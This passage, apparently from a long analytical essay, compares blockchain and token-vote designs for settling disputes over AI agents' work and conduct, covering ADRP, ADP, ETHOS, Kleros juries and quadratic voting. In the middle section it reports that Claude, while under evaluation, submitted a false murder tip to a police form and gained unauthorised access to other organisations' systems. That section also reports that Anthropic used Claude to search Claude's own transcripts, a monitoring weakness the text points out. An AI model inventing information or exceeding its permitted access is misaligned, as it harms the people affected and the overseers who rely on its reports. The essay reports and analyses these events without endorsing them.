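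According to The Sociable, any agent can adopt the Internet Court standard immediately. But the summary of Unchained's interview with Albert Castellana, the head of GenLayer Labs, describes what would happen once GenLayer's own network went live, so the network was not yet running at the time. The promise of a verdict in minutes was therefore based on the system's design, with no record of real cases to test it against.

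### Two internet-drafts

Two other proposals are internet-drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft without others' agreement, and each version expires after six months. Neither has been adopted as a standard, and both are individual proposals by people whose companies would benefit from them.

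*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), short for Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, lets agents report problems, but only the people or companies behind them can file a dispute. The buying agent would flag the missing revenue figures, and its owner would have 72 hours to file the dispute and pay a 10 percent fee, here $20. If the order contained automatic checks and the file passed all of them, software would settle the dispute. Otherwise, a panel of five AI arbitrators would have four hours to rule. Disputes over more than $1,000 go to human arbitrators.

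Unlike an ERC-8183 evaluator, the panel can divide the money. In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a buyer who wanted Portland, Oregon, but hadn't named the state. The buyer gets $175 back and loses half of the $25 fee. If a panel treated the data order the same way and refunded 30 percent, the buyer would recover $60 and lose $10 of the fee. An appeal would cost $30, and a second panel's decision would be final.

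The fee discourages frivolous complaints, but it also rules out those over the smallest sums. The minimum fee is $1, and the median agent in Xiong and colleagues' payment data from Base had received only 70 cents in total.

Stone deliberately avoids stake. SwarmSync, Stone's company, chooses the list of arbitrators, and a verifiable random draw picks the panel for each case. Stone postpones stake-weighted pools until lawyers have considered, among other things, whether US law would treat the stakes as securities. Stone admits in the draft that four colluding arbitrators could fix a ruling and that one operator could dominate the list, and presents decentralisation as the long-term solution to dominance by one operator. A few wallets dominate UMA's open vote, so there is little reason to expect decentralisation to solve this problem.

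The draft is also inconsistent about what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. One passage recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel, but a table gives the default as a refund to the buyer, which would let a buyer win by knocking the arbitrators offline. Stone says that about 40 percent of Kleros cases depend on unclear specifications, which sounds plausible, but the acknowledgements credit the figure to one of the AI agents in a brainstorming session.

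*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), or ADP, mainly sets a format for complaints, evidence and rulings. It links each step to the one before with a hash, so that nobody can change the record later without being detected. Agents can file disputes themselves, and the judges can be people, AI models or a mixture. This version expired in April 2026.

ADP would help the two agents prove what the order said and which file arrived, which is useful, but they already agree about both. ADP lets the company running the dispute service choose the judges, and recommends only that it consider factors such as qualifications, cost and the results of bias audits. A seller that steered thousands of cases to one service could therefore have considerable influence over how it picks judges, and every resulting ruling would still carry a valid signature. ADRP is more specific about selection, though it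 has one company compile the list of judges.

### A marketplace that gave up on peer voting

Abba Baba, a marketplace for agents, started with a vote and abandoned it. In its first version, larger disputes went to five randomly selected agents from the marketplace, who had 48 hours to vote. They staked their reputation scores instead of tokens. Abba Baba (2026) gives four reasons for removing the system:

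- Two days was too long to lock up an agent's money over a $25 job.
- Agents could coordinate to vote for one another.
- Agents were reluctant to serve because they had to risk their scores.
- The extra code didn't produce better rulings.

The company publishes no figures for any of this, so it's hard to tell whether agents colluded or the company only feared they would. Its complaint about participation suggests that Abba Baba's penalty for a wrong vote was large enough to put honest voters off, whereas UMA's is too small to deter much. A penalty on everyone in the minority can't easily avoid both problems, because it also hits voters who were merely unlucky or mistaken.

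In the second version, software decides the clear cases, such as when nothing arrived at all. If the dispute is about the quality of the work, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku reads the evidence and recommends a refund, a payment or a split. The company's staff decide if the model is unavailable or its recommendation is uncertain. The loser's score falls by three points and the winner's rises by one, and agents with low scores can only take small jobs.

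This is faster. By default, a buyer has five minutes to open a dispute, and the evaluation begins about five seconds later. That is enough time for an agent that has already counted the blank cells, but too little for a person to check what the agent submits. The change also gave the decision to the company, much as Polymarket's clarifications did, so there are no longer voters for an attacker to bribe. When Abba Baba described the system in February 2026, it ran on a test network, so it too had not yet faced anyone trying to steal real money.

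### When small claims add up

The data dispute is a poor target for capture because the ruling can directly move at most the $200 in escrow, and corrupting a vote will nearly always cost more than that. Polymarket traders, by contrast, can keep buying shares until a false ruling would pay them a very large sum.

Consider a court that decides cases by stake-weighted majority, with $1 million of tokens staked. An attacker who owns half of them, just enough to win, loses $50,000 if a scandal lowers the token's price by 10 percent. Now suppose the attacker also runs selling agents that have sold the same incomplete file to 1,000 buyers, and all the disputes come up in the same week:

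| | One claim | 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from false rulings | $200 | $200,000 |
| Loss on the attacker's tokens | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Result | −$49,800 | +$150,000 |

The attack becomes profitable at 251 claims. If the token became worthless, the attacker would lose $500,000 but would still profit after 2,500 claims. A court that checked each dispute separately would find each one too small to be worth corrupting.

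Random panels don't remove this danger. With panels of five, the attacker with 9 percent of GenLayer's stake, split among 100 validators, would have a majority in about 93 of the 1,000 cases, worth almost $19,000, without bribing anyone. Most of those rulings would be reversed if the buyers appealed. But each buyer has lost only $200, would have to post a bond, and may not know that 92 others are in the same position.

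So far there isn't much to steal. Xiong and colleagues found that agents on Base had received an average of $16.74 each. At that average, 1,000 agents would have received $16,740 in total, less than the $50,000 that the attacker in the table stands to lose. The problem becomes serious if agent commerce grows faster than the value of the stakes that secure its courts.

Cheap identities make such a scheme harder to notice because the 1,000 sales can come from 1,000 apparently unrelated sellers. They also weaken limits on claim size. Abba Baba protects each buyer by capping jobs at $10 for agents with the lowest scores, but someone who can register 1,000 agents can still put $10,000 at risk.

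Conflicts of interest may be worse in a marketplace where agents judge one another than on Polymarket. A Polymarket voter has to place a bet to have a conflict, and researchers can sometimes find the bet. In an agent marketplace, a voter may only be hoping for future business from the seller. Voters who sell data also gain from any ruling that lets sellers leave out revenue figures. An independent evaluator has a similar problem if most of the jobs it judges involve one large seller. Buyers and sellers both have to accept an evaluator before a job starts, so the large seller can refuse strict ones.

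Judges that run on the same few models create a risk unrelated to stake. Their mistakes overlap, so an appeal may only repeat the first opinion. A seller who knows which models will judge the work can privately test files on them until one passes. The buyer could respond by requiring a revenue figure in every row and having software count the blanks. A dishonest seller would then fill the 3,000 blanks with invented figures, and the judges would have to check some of them against the companies' accounts to detect the fraud.

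## Proposals for disputes over AI behaviour and control of models

In the data dispute, the buyer and seller had agreed on an order and put money in escrow. People harmed by an AI system may never have dealt with it, and there may be no money to return. Some designers of blockchain courts want their courts to hear these complaints too. Others propose token votes on how AI agents should behave or who controls them.

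### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

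On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and left out some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

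Nobody disputes that Claude sent the tip or that the tip was false. The open questions are how serious this was, who was at fault, and what Anthropic should have to do. The police said technology companies must do everything needed to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Who was at fault depends on which rule applies. Claude was instructed to perform example tasks on whatever page it got, and the obvious task on a page for tips is to send one. If the rule is to follow instructions, Claude did so and the people who wrote them made the mistake. But most people would apply the rule that nobody should invent information about a murder, whatever their instructions. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thought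 clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. The company also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

### Who investigates now

The developer usually investigates first, because it has the records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those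 and found no other case as serious.

So Anthropic relied on Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. It's hard to see who else could have read 9.2 million transcripts, but models tend to make the same mistakes, and a model reviewing transcripts may overlook behaviour it is prone to itself.

Outside assessors now have more access than before. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), a six-member METR team has "employee-like access" to the company, including company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

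OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review that is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Transluce takes no payment, and its staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of them used only inside OpenAI. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about the internal models.

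Transluce can at least tell the public what it asked for and didn't get. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a comparable right for its own team of six, who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce has a form of appeal, though within the organisation under review. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

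Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

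Assessors don't always face such limits on what they can publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the companies took part voluntarily.

These assessors can establish what happened and embarrass a company, but they can't hear a complaint from a murder victim's family or order compensation. Regulators and courts can do more, at least in principle. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies and notified each agency. A court can compel a company to hand over documents, and a plaintiff doesn't need to own anything to sue. Courts are slow and expensive, but *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) notes that even DAO members have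 to use the ordinary legal system for disputes that nobody can write into software.

### ETHOS

The most detailed proposal for moving these disputes onto a blockchain is ETHOS, the Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System, which Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, present as a global system for regulating AI agents. It would work roughly like this:

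1. A registry gives each agent an identity and one of four risk levels. Agents at the highest level, such as those built for mass surveillance, are banned.
2. Oracles report on how the agent performs. Validators, who have staked tokens, check the reports and approve them by majority. Those who approve false data can lose part of their stake.
3. A DAO of developers, regulators, ethicists, users and others votes on general rules and on whether to approve high-risk agents.
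4. When somebody files a dispute, verifiers chosen for their reputation check the agent's records.
5. Software carries out the ruling. It can pay compensation, impose a fine, restrict the agent's access to data or require changes to its programming.

Stake therefore matters mainly in the second step. In the DAO, experts may get more votes on subjects they know, so a doctor's vote could count for more in a decision about a medical agent. Members also gain influence by participating reliably over time. Weighting votes this way is better than counting tokens, provided that the experts are right more often.

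Chaffer and colleagues don't settle who decides which members are experts. If existing members decide, the first group to join can name its friends as experts. If professional bodies decide, the DAO still depends on trusted officials, whom companies can lobby. Many of the people who know most about AI systems work for the companies that build them, so giving experts more weight could increase those companies' influence even if they buy no tokens.

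Money can also bring influence indirectly, because validators must stake tokens and those with a record of accurate checks may receive more voting power in the DAO. If ETHOS measured accuracy by agreement with the majority, as UMA does, a group that controlled most of the validators could approve false reports, be counted as accurate, and gain votes.

An earlier design, *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023), removes this route. It doesn't require judges to stake, because "not everyone can afford it", and instead gives control to people who have built a reputation by resolving disputes. But reputations can be faked if the system that records them is weak. In the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, anyone could post a fake rating for less than a cent. The design also lets the parties reject the judges' decision. That may suit two companies that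 want to keep working together, but it would also let a developer accused of harming the public reject a ruling against it.

To show how ETHOS would handle a dispute, Chaffer and colleagues imagine an agent that distributes disaster relief. It sends supplies to large cities first because they are easier to reach, and remote communities go without. Chaffer and colleagues argue that a permanent record of the agent's inputs and decisions would eliminate disputes over the facts. It might, but the communities object to the agent's priorities, not the facts, and even a perfect record wouldn't show whether those priorities were fair. Chaffer and colleagues explain in detail how to check the record but say very little about how to reach a ruling from it.

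In the Philadelphia case, ETHOS might not have applied. Claude was working on a task inside Anthropic, and a registry only covers agents that somebody has registered. Software can freeze an agent or fine its owner only if it controls the agent's permissions or the owner's money. Anthropic would have had to put its internal tests under ETHOS, either voluntarily or because a government required it.

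Chaffer and colleagues call their work aspirational and admit that nobody has tested it, that its parts may not fit together, and that countries may never agree on common standards. The technical standards are also at an early stage. Xia, Li and colleagues found in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had become final.

### The Judicial DAO

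*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) addresses a different problem, that an AI agent often plans its work, does it and judges the result. Ruan proposes dividing these powers among three branches. One sets the rules for a task, another carries it out, and a third checks the output and refers disputes to a "Judicial DAO". Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the design uses NetX's blockchain and token.

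In Ruan's worked example, a cross-border financial settlement, the Judicial DAO is a panel of three people with 72 hours to decide, rather than the vote of token holders its name suggests. The panel finds that no agent made an error. The process is much closer to ordinary commercial arbitration than to UMA, and a large token holder can't outvote the panel.

The panel has an older problem, a conflict of interest, because one of its three members is an officer of the firm that complained. If the other two members are equally likely to vote either way and the officer always sides with the firm, the firm wins 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the officer were impartial. A small panel protects against rich voters, but each appointment has a large effect on the outcome.

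*AgentCity* (2026), a related proposal, lets human adjudicators override the system's decisions unless blockchain records link them to an agent doing work in the case. This rule would exclude the supplier's allies but not necessarily an officer of a client that complained, and it would miss anyone who used a fresh account.

*AgentCity* also requires every adjudicator to deposit a stake, by default 5,000 units. Adjudicators can lose this deposit, but it doesn't buy extra votes, so the richest don't gain more power. However, a fixed deposit deters only small bribes, and somebody still has to decide that an adjudicator ruled dishonestly before taking the deposit.

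Ruan invented the example to show how the parts fit together, so it isn't evidence of how often such a panel would be right. Ruan also concedes that the theory needs more work on when participants would accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate.

### What token holders could decide about a model

Some proposals would let token holders set policy as well as judge complaints. *Governance by Design* (2026) suggests that the foundation behind OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, adopt "stake-weighted voting for major decisions" and use staked jurors for arbitration. Users, operators and affected communities would have representatives in a forum, but people harmed by an agent could vote on major decisions only if they held stake.

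The effect of such a vote depends on who controls the software and the computers. A foundation can change the official version of its code, choose what to publish under its name and spend its money. If the code is public, anyone who dislikes the decision can keep running an old copy. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can ignore any rules token holders vote for, unless it has signed a contract or handed over control.

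Existing token votes mostly influence models without controlling them. Bittensor's scores determine what a model earns, and some participants in the Inclusive.AI experiment doubted that developers would act on their votes.

A vote to release a model is different, because nobody can reverse it. Suppose a DAO controlled the only copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and its software published them automatically after a successful vote. An attacker would need to win only once, because a later vote couldn't retrieve the copies. A captured vote to keep the model private would do less permanent damage, since the DAO could still release it later. Yet a simple majority rule requires the same share of votes for both decisions.

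### Putting the Philadelphia case to a vote

If the Philadelphia police had taken their complaint to a court of token holders, the voters would have been people who had bought the court's token, probably mostly investors in AI and cryptocurrency. Anthropic and its competitors could have bought tokens. The police department might conceivably have held some too, but the relatives of murder victims in Philadelphia seem very unlikely to have done so.

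The harm is also hard for voters to quantify. Because the tip went to spam, it probably took up very little of the investigators' time. The police stressed in their statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". A family that learned an AI system had made up a lead in its relative's case might be badly upset, and a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The software could slash somebody's stake for this, but voters would have no basis in the case for deciding how much.

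Voters would have little evidence of their own. The police have the form Claude submitted, and Anthropic has the transcript, the exact instructions and whatever its monitoring recorded. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, and that outsiders who test only the finished product miss problems that arise earlier. In this case, voters would want to know who allowed Claude to submit forms on live websites and when Anthropic first noticed the tip. Publishing all the evidence would help them, but it could also reveal details of an open murder case.

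With so little information, voters would need a Schelling point, an answer each expects the others to choose. The obvious one is the assessment in Anthropic's own report, which describes the impact as minimal. UMA's voters already follow Polymarket's clarifications in much the same way. Token holders could therefore endorse the developer's judgement of itself even if none of them were corrupt.

### The argument against weighting by stake

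The general case against stake-weighted votes in these disputes goes like this:

1. Such a vote is reliable only when voters can check an agreed fact.
2. It's safe only when a false ruling gains an attacker less than it costs them.
3. It's fair only when the people affected accepted the process or can at least use it.
4. Its mistakes are tolerable only when money can put them right.
5. Disputes over AI behaviour meet these conditions less often than bets do.
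6. So stake-weighted votes suit them worse than they suit bets.

The first premise is sound, but bets and disputes about AI differ less than they seem to. Voters in the Zelensky market had to decide what counts as a suit, while a dispute about AI can be factual, such as whether an agent submitted a particular form. Still, a bet comes with a written rule and a list of possible answers, even if they are badly drafted, whereas a complaint about an AI system often starts with an argument about what the rule should have been.

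The second premise does the most damage. The gains from a ruling on whether a company may sell or release a model have no rough ceiling like a betting market's open interest. Suppose an order to withdraw a model would cost its developer $100 million. With UMA's 65 percent threshold and a 10 percent fall in the token's price after a false ruling, the staked tokens would have to be worth more than

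$100 million / (0.65 × 0.10) = about $1.54 billion

before it stopped being worthwhile for the developer to buy the result. A competitor might gain just as much from the opposite ruling. A P + epsilon bribe would be cheaper still, and the largest AI companies could clearly afford to promise one.

Victims need a way to bring a complaint and judges who aren't biased against them. The third premise doesn't claim that they should also have votes, which they don't have in ordinary courts and which would alarm most people. Chaffer and colleagues mention the lawsuits over contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, which ended in a $626 million settlement. The residents didn't have to buy a share in the court before suing. A token court could let anyone complain for free, but its voters would still be people who had invested in it. If the same token also funded an AI project, these voters would tend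 to profit when people used more AI, and so might share a bias that adding more voters wouldn't cancel out.

Unlike the families in Philadelphia, bettors also had a choice about taking part. They could read the market's rules and stay away, even if many didn't.

The fourth premise is true, but it applies to every kind of judge. No court can give back the hours detectives spend on a false lead, or recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Irreversible harm is still a specific objection to relying on stake, because a fall in the token's price comes too late to help the victims, whereas the operator of a betting market can at least refund the losers.

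The conclusion is therefore strongest for decisions about releasing, withdrawing or controlling a model, where the gains are large and mistakes are permanent. It is much weaker for small factual complaints with a fixed penalty. A vote on whether an agent sent a particular message would be about as good as a vote on whether a company sold its bitcoin.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders of token votes can argue that the present system is also captured, because a developer that investigates its own model has an interest in the outcome and decides it alone. Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I (2024), in *Incentivized Symbiosis*, argue that a few corporations already hold too much power over AI and that blockchains could act as a check on them. (The third author is an AI trading agent.) A vote dominated by ten large holders might be an improvement on a decision by the developer alone,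 since the ten could at least disagree.

Good evidence supports the first half of this reply. Anthropic's initial search missed an incident, OpenAI decides what Transluce may see, and both companies chose their own assessors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR's right to publish without a veto partly answers these objections, but it doesn't help if Anthropic ends the arrangement.

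But this supports having an outside judge, and a token vote is only one way to get one. It may not even do that, because the developer can buy the tokens. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was gathering transcripts for people outside the company to read. METR had no stake in the result and didn't need one, but token holders, however many there were, couldn't have done the same work without access to the transcripts.

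A better reply is that stake needn't determine voting weight. ETHOS relies partly on expertise and reputation, *AgentCity* uses equal deposits, and Ruan's example uses a small panel. These designs avoid the simplest kind of capture, in which somebody buys the majority. But they raise the question of who picks the experts or the panel, which is also the complaint about METR and OpenAI's assessors.

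Defenders can also point out that AI agents work across borders, where a victim may not know whom to sue, while a blockchain court is open to anyone with an internet connection. This is an advantage when the agent's owner has deposited money in the court's software. Otherwise, a victim who wins a ruling still has to ask a national court to enforce it.

Chaffer and colleagues make a more promising proposal for victims, which is to require high-risk agents to carry insurance. An injured person could then be paid even if they held no tokens and the agent's owner had no money. Insurers have their own reason to deny claims, so somebody would still have to judge the disputed ones. But payment would no longer depend on slashing dishonest voters, and insurers would have a reason to charge more for agents that send false tips to the police.

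## Changing who votes and how much each vote counts

The simplest way to reduce rich voters' influence without abandoning voting is to give them fewer votes per token. Under quadratic voting, which the Inclusive.AI experiment tried, an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, only ten times as many as someone with 100 tokens.

### Square-root weights and caps

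Quadratic voting would make a majority much more expensive to buy if every buyer used a single account. But a buyer can open 100 accounts and put 100 tokens in each. Each account then has 10 votes, so the same 10,000 tokens give 1,000 votes instead of 100. In general, w tokens split evenly among n accounts give

n × √(w / n) = √(n × w)

votes, so using four times as many accounts doubles the total.

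Supporters of quadratic voting have argued that fees would limit this, because the attacker has to pay to fund each account and to vote from it. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, worked out what an attacker would do about the fees. If each account costs c tokens in fees, the best plan is to put another c tokens in each one, which gives

votes = budget / (2√c).

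With a fee of one token per account, a budget of 10,000 tokens pays for 5,000 accounts and 5,000 votes. A fee of four tokens cuts this to 2,500 votes. Either way, an attacker with twice the money gets twice the votes, which the square root was supposed to prevent.

Bennett and colleagues then replayed the ten latest votes in each of five DAOs. At Uniswap, an attacker would have needed $302.6 million in tokens, on average, to match the combined votes of everyone who voted under the ordinary rule. Under quadratic voting, about $75,000 split across many accounts would have been enough, whereas the same sum in a single account would have bought only 0.4 percent of the votes needed. Rules that penalise large accounts more heavily were even cheaper to attack. If votes equalled the fourth root of an account's tokens, the attack would have cost $1,300.

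These figures hold only if every honest voter keeps all their tokens in one account and nobody reacts. The Uniswap attacker would also have to open roughly 130,000 accounts, each holding about 28 cents' worth of tokens, and somebody would probably notice. Large honest holders could split their tokens too, which would more or less restore one token, one vote, with extra fees, but honest voters shouldn't need thousands of accounts to keep up with an attacker. An attack might cost $75,000 against unprepared voters, but a real one could cost a lot more.

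Caps have the same weakness. If no account can cast more than 100 votes, someone with 10,000 tokens can spread them over 100 accounts and still cast 10,000 votes. Lui and Sun's proposed cap on Bittensor stakes has this problem too. Bennett and colleagues prove that no rule based only on an account's balance can avoid it, because an attacker can find a balance that earns some votes and open as many accounts with that balance as they can afford. A fee that rose with each extra account a person opened would work, but charging it would require identifying which accounts belonged to the same person.

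As an alternative, they suggest counting the votes twice, once by square roots and once by tokens, and requiring a majority in both counts. Splitting tokens would help an attacker only in the first count. But anyone who wants to block a correct answer could do so by denying it a majority in either count. When the counts disagree, a DAO can leave its money where it is, but a court has to decide which side wins by default.

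Quadratic voting is also an odd choice for disputes about facts. Its inventors wanted to give more say to people who care more about a policy, with each extra vote costing more than the last. But a voter's desire for an answer is no evidence that the answer is true, and the people who want it most may be those who have bet on it.

A court or DAO could instead limit how much money a vote can transfer. *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles*, an untested proposal on an Ethereum forum, would send inspectors with verified identities to any animal shelter that asked a DAO for a grant. If a shelter requested $500,000 and the inspectors judged that it could use only $12,000, token holders could approve at most $12,000. A commenter pointed out that the shelter could bribe the inspectors instead of the voters, and recommended making inspectors post bonds. The proposer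 objected that a $10,000 bond would exclude honest local volunteers and leave the job to wealthy people.

### Locks and holding periods

Locks are meant to stop people from borrowing votes. Curve, a crypto exchange, gives votes only to people who lock up its tokens, with more votes for longer locks. This rules out flash loans, which is why *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) contrasts Curve with Beanstalk. A lock that lasts for months also makes a ten-day loan useless, and it does more than UMA's seven-day wait to stop an attacker from selling before the token's price falls.

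The details of the rule can favour newcomers, though. *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025) explains that a Curve voter's power shrinks steadily over time. A loyal holder who locks 100 tokens for the four-year maximum loses half of their voting power after two years, so a newcomer who then locks 51 tokens for four years can outvote them. The holder can prevent this by extending the lock, but has to remember to do it.

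Other systems do the opposite and give tokens more weight the longer someone has held them. This protects existing holders against a sudden buyer, but it rewards anyone who plans ahead. The owner of BornTooLate.eth, whom critics blamed for the Ukraine ruling, had started collecting UMA tokens over a year earlier. A bonus for tokens held for a year would have increased that wallet's influence relative to someone who had bought the month before. Bennett and colleagues also note that a patient attacker can fund many accounts months in advance.

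Locks also reduce the number of tokens an attacker has to outvote. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 DAOs, 15 of which require people to lock their tokens before they can vote. At Curve, holders had locked about 38 percent of all tokens in September 2025. At Stargate, which moves tokens between blockchains, holders had locked only 1.1 percent, so an attacker who locked slightly more than that for the same length of time could have won any simple majority vote.

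Curve's votes seem less concentrated than Uniswap's. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for Curve and 0.996 for Uniswap, and finds that control takes 23 participants on Curve and 11 on Uniswap. But the Uniswap figures come from earlier research, and the two exchanges differ in many other ways. A lock could also lower the Gini coefficient by discouraging people with tiny holdings from registering to vote, without weakening the largest voters.

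Balancer, a less encouraging example, gives votes to people who lock its tokens for up to a year. Humpy, the trader behind the Compound proposal, still gathered enough votes in 2022 to direct rewards to favoured pools. A one-year lock won't deter someone who expects to profit from the votes for years.

Locks don't prevent vote buying either, because a holder can leave their tokens locked and sell control of the votes. Holders may even be more willing to sell their votes because they can't sell the tokens.

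### Random juries

A large holder is also less certain to win if a lottery chooses the voters, as in Kleros, where the odds depend on stake. For a jury of three, someone with 30 percent of the stake gets at least two seats with a probability of

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

or about 22 percent. The table shows how often a holder would get a majority of the seats on juries of the sizes that Kleros's appeals go through:

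| Jurors | Holder has 30% of the stake | Holder has 60% of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 7 | 13% | 71% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% |
| 31 | 1% | 87% |

Larger juries protect well against a minority holder but make a majority holder more likely to win. Someone with exactly half the stake has a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the jury's size.

A jury of three gives a holder with 60 percent of the stake less power than a simple majority vote of all stakers, which that holder would always win. But it gives more power to a holder with 30 percent, who could never win such a vote alone.

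These odds depend on the holder's share of the tokens staked in the court that hears the case, which may be very different from their share of all tokens. Kleros jurors stake their tokens in particular courts. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, warn about strategic voting in specialised courts with few jurors. Suppose jurors have staked 100 million tokens across all courts but only 2 million in a court for AI disputes. An attacker with 3 million tokens in other courts could move them there. With 3 percent of the total stake, the attacker would then hold 60 percent of the stake in that court and have a 65 percent chance of controlling a jury of three.

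Kyriakides and colleagues also report that people who can afford larger stakes often dominate Kleros's juror pools, and that some jurors treat the work mainly as a way to earn a return on their tokens. A Kleros jury is therefore not a random sample of the public, though this doesn't make its rulings wrong.

### Credentials and Kleros in Argentina

A court can restrict its lottery to people with a relevant qualification. Courts usually do this by giving each qualified person a soulbound token, a digital credential that its owner isn't supposed to be able to transfer. A rich attacker then needs qualified allies as well as money.

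Kleros is trying this in Argentina, where its ordinary juries already hear small disputes. The Suprema Corte de Justicia de Mendoza's *Convenio Marco de Colaboración y Asistencia* (2024) is an agreement between the province's highest court and Kleros. Under it, a local court in Lavalle sends Kleros anonymised disputes between neighbours or between consumers and businesses. The jurors give an opinion, which the judge may consider or ignore. Kleros reports that in an earlier test based on a real car accident, the jurors unanimously agreed with the original court, but a single case can't show how often jurors and courts would agree.

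The number of cases is still small. In its annual update, Kleros (2026) counts three official cases in Lavalle, nearly 15 for the consumer protection office in the city of Junín, and nearly 120 for Lemon, a financial technology company. The judge in Lavalle can ignore the juries' opinions, so nobody would spend much to capture one, and those three cases provide little evidence of how well the juries resist capture.

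A national rule from August 2025 could give such juries more authority. The Subsecretaría de Defensa del Consumidor y Lealtad Comercial's *Disposición 893/2025* (2025) lets a company set up a customer ombudsman, either one person or a panel with an odd number of members, including at least one lawyer with experience in consumer law. The company nominates the candidates, the national consumer protection office approves them, and a lottery can then choose a panel for each dispute.

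Kleros exaggerates when it says the rule gives it "legal force comparable to that of traditional court decisions". The scheme is voluntary, whereas a court can bind a company that never agreed to take part. A ruling binds the company only if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court. The rule also doesn't mention Kleros, which would have to get its panel members approved like anyone else.

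Kleros has written software for panels of this kind. Under Kleros' *feat*, the code that introduced it, panel members must hold either a token for accredited lawyers or one for accredited consumer lawyers, and each panel needs at least one consumer lawyer. The lottery still favours those with more stake, so a company could lend a friendly lawyer tokens to stake, and that lawyer would serve more often. A lone consumer lawyer on a panel of three could also be outvoted.

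The safety of this system depends on who issues the credentials. Under the Argentine rule, the company facing the complaints chooses the candidates, so it can pick lenient ones. The state's approval and the customer's right to refuse a ruling limit the damage. In Kleros's code, the contract's owner can change which tokens count as credentials, and so could admit a new group of jurors without buying any stake.

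By spring 2026, the software had no track record in real cases. In February, Kleros (2026) reported its first successful test of a dispute open only to jurors with certain credentials, in a trial version of its court. In May, Kleros (2026) was still preparing the stable version and reported a security finding that the tokens used as credentials could be transferable. If so, a lawyer could sell one to someone who had never studied law. Kleros has also been researching how to group jurors with similar credentials, and whether someone could manipulate the groups or stake strategically to target certain kinds of jurors.

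An issuer of credentials would be harder to choose for disputes about AI. A bar association can check whether somebody is a lawyer, but no equivalent body certifies people to judge an AI system's behaviour. ETHOS's extra votes for experts have the same problem. Reputation earned through past rulings needs no issuer, but people trying to capture the system could earn it by agreeing with one another.

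### One person, one vote

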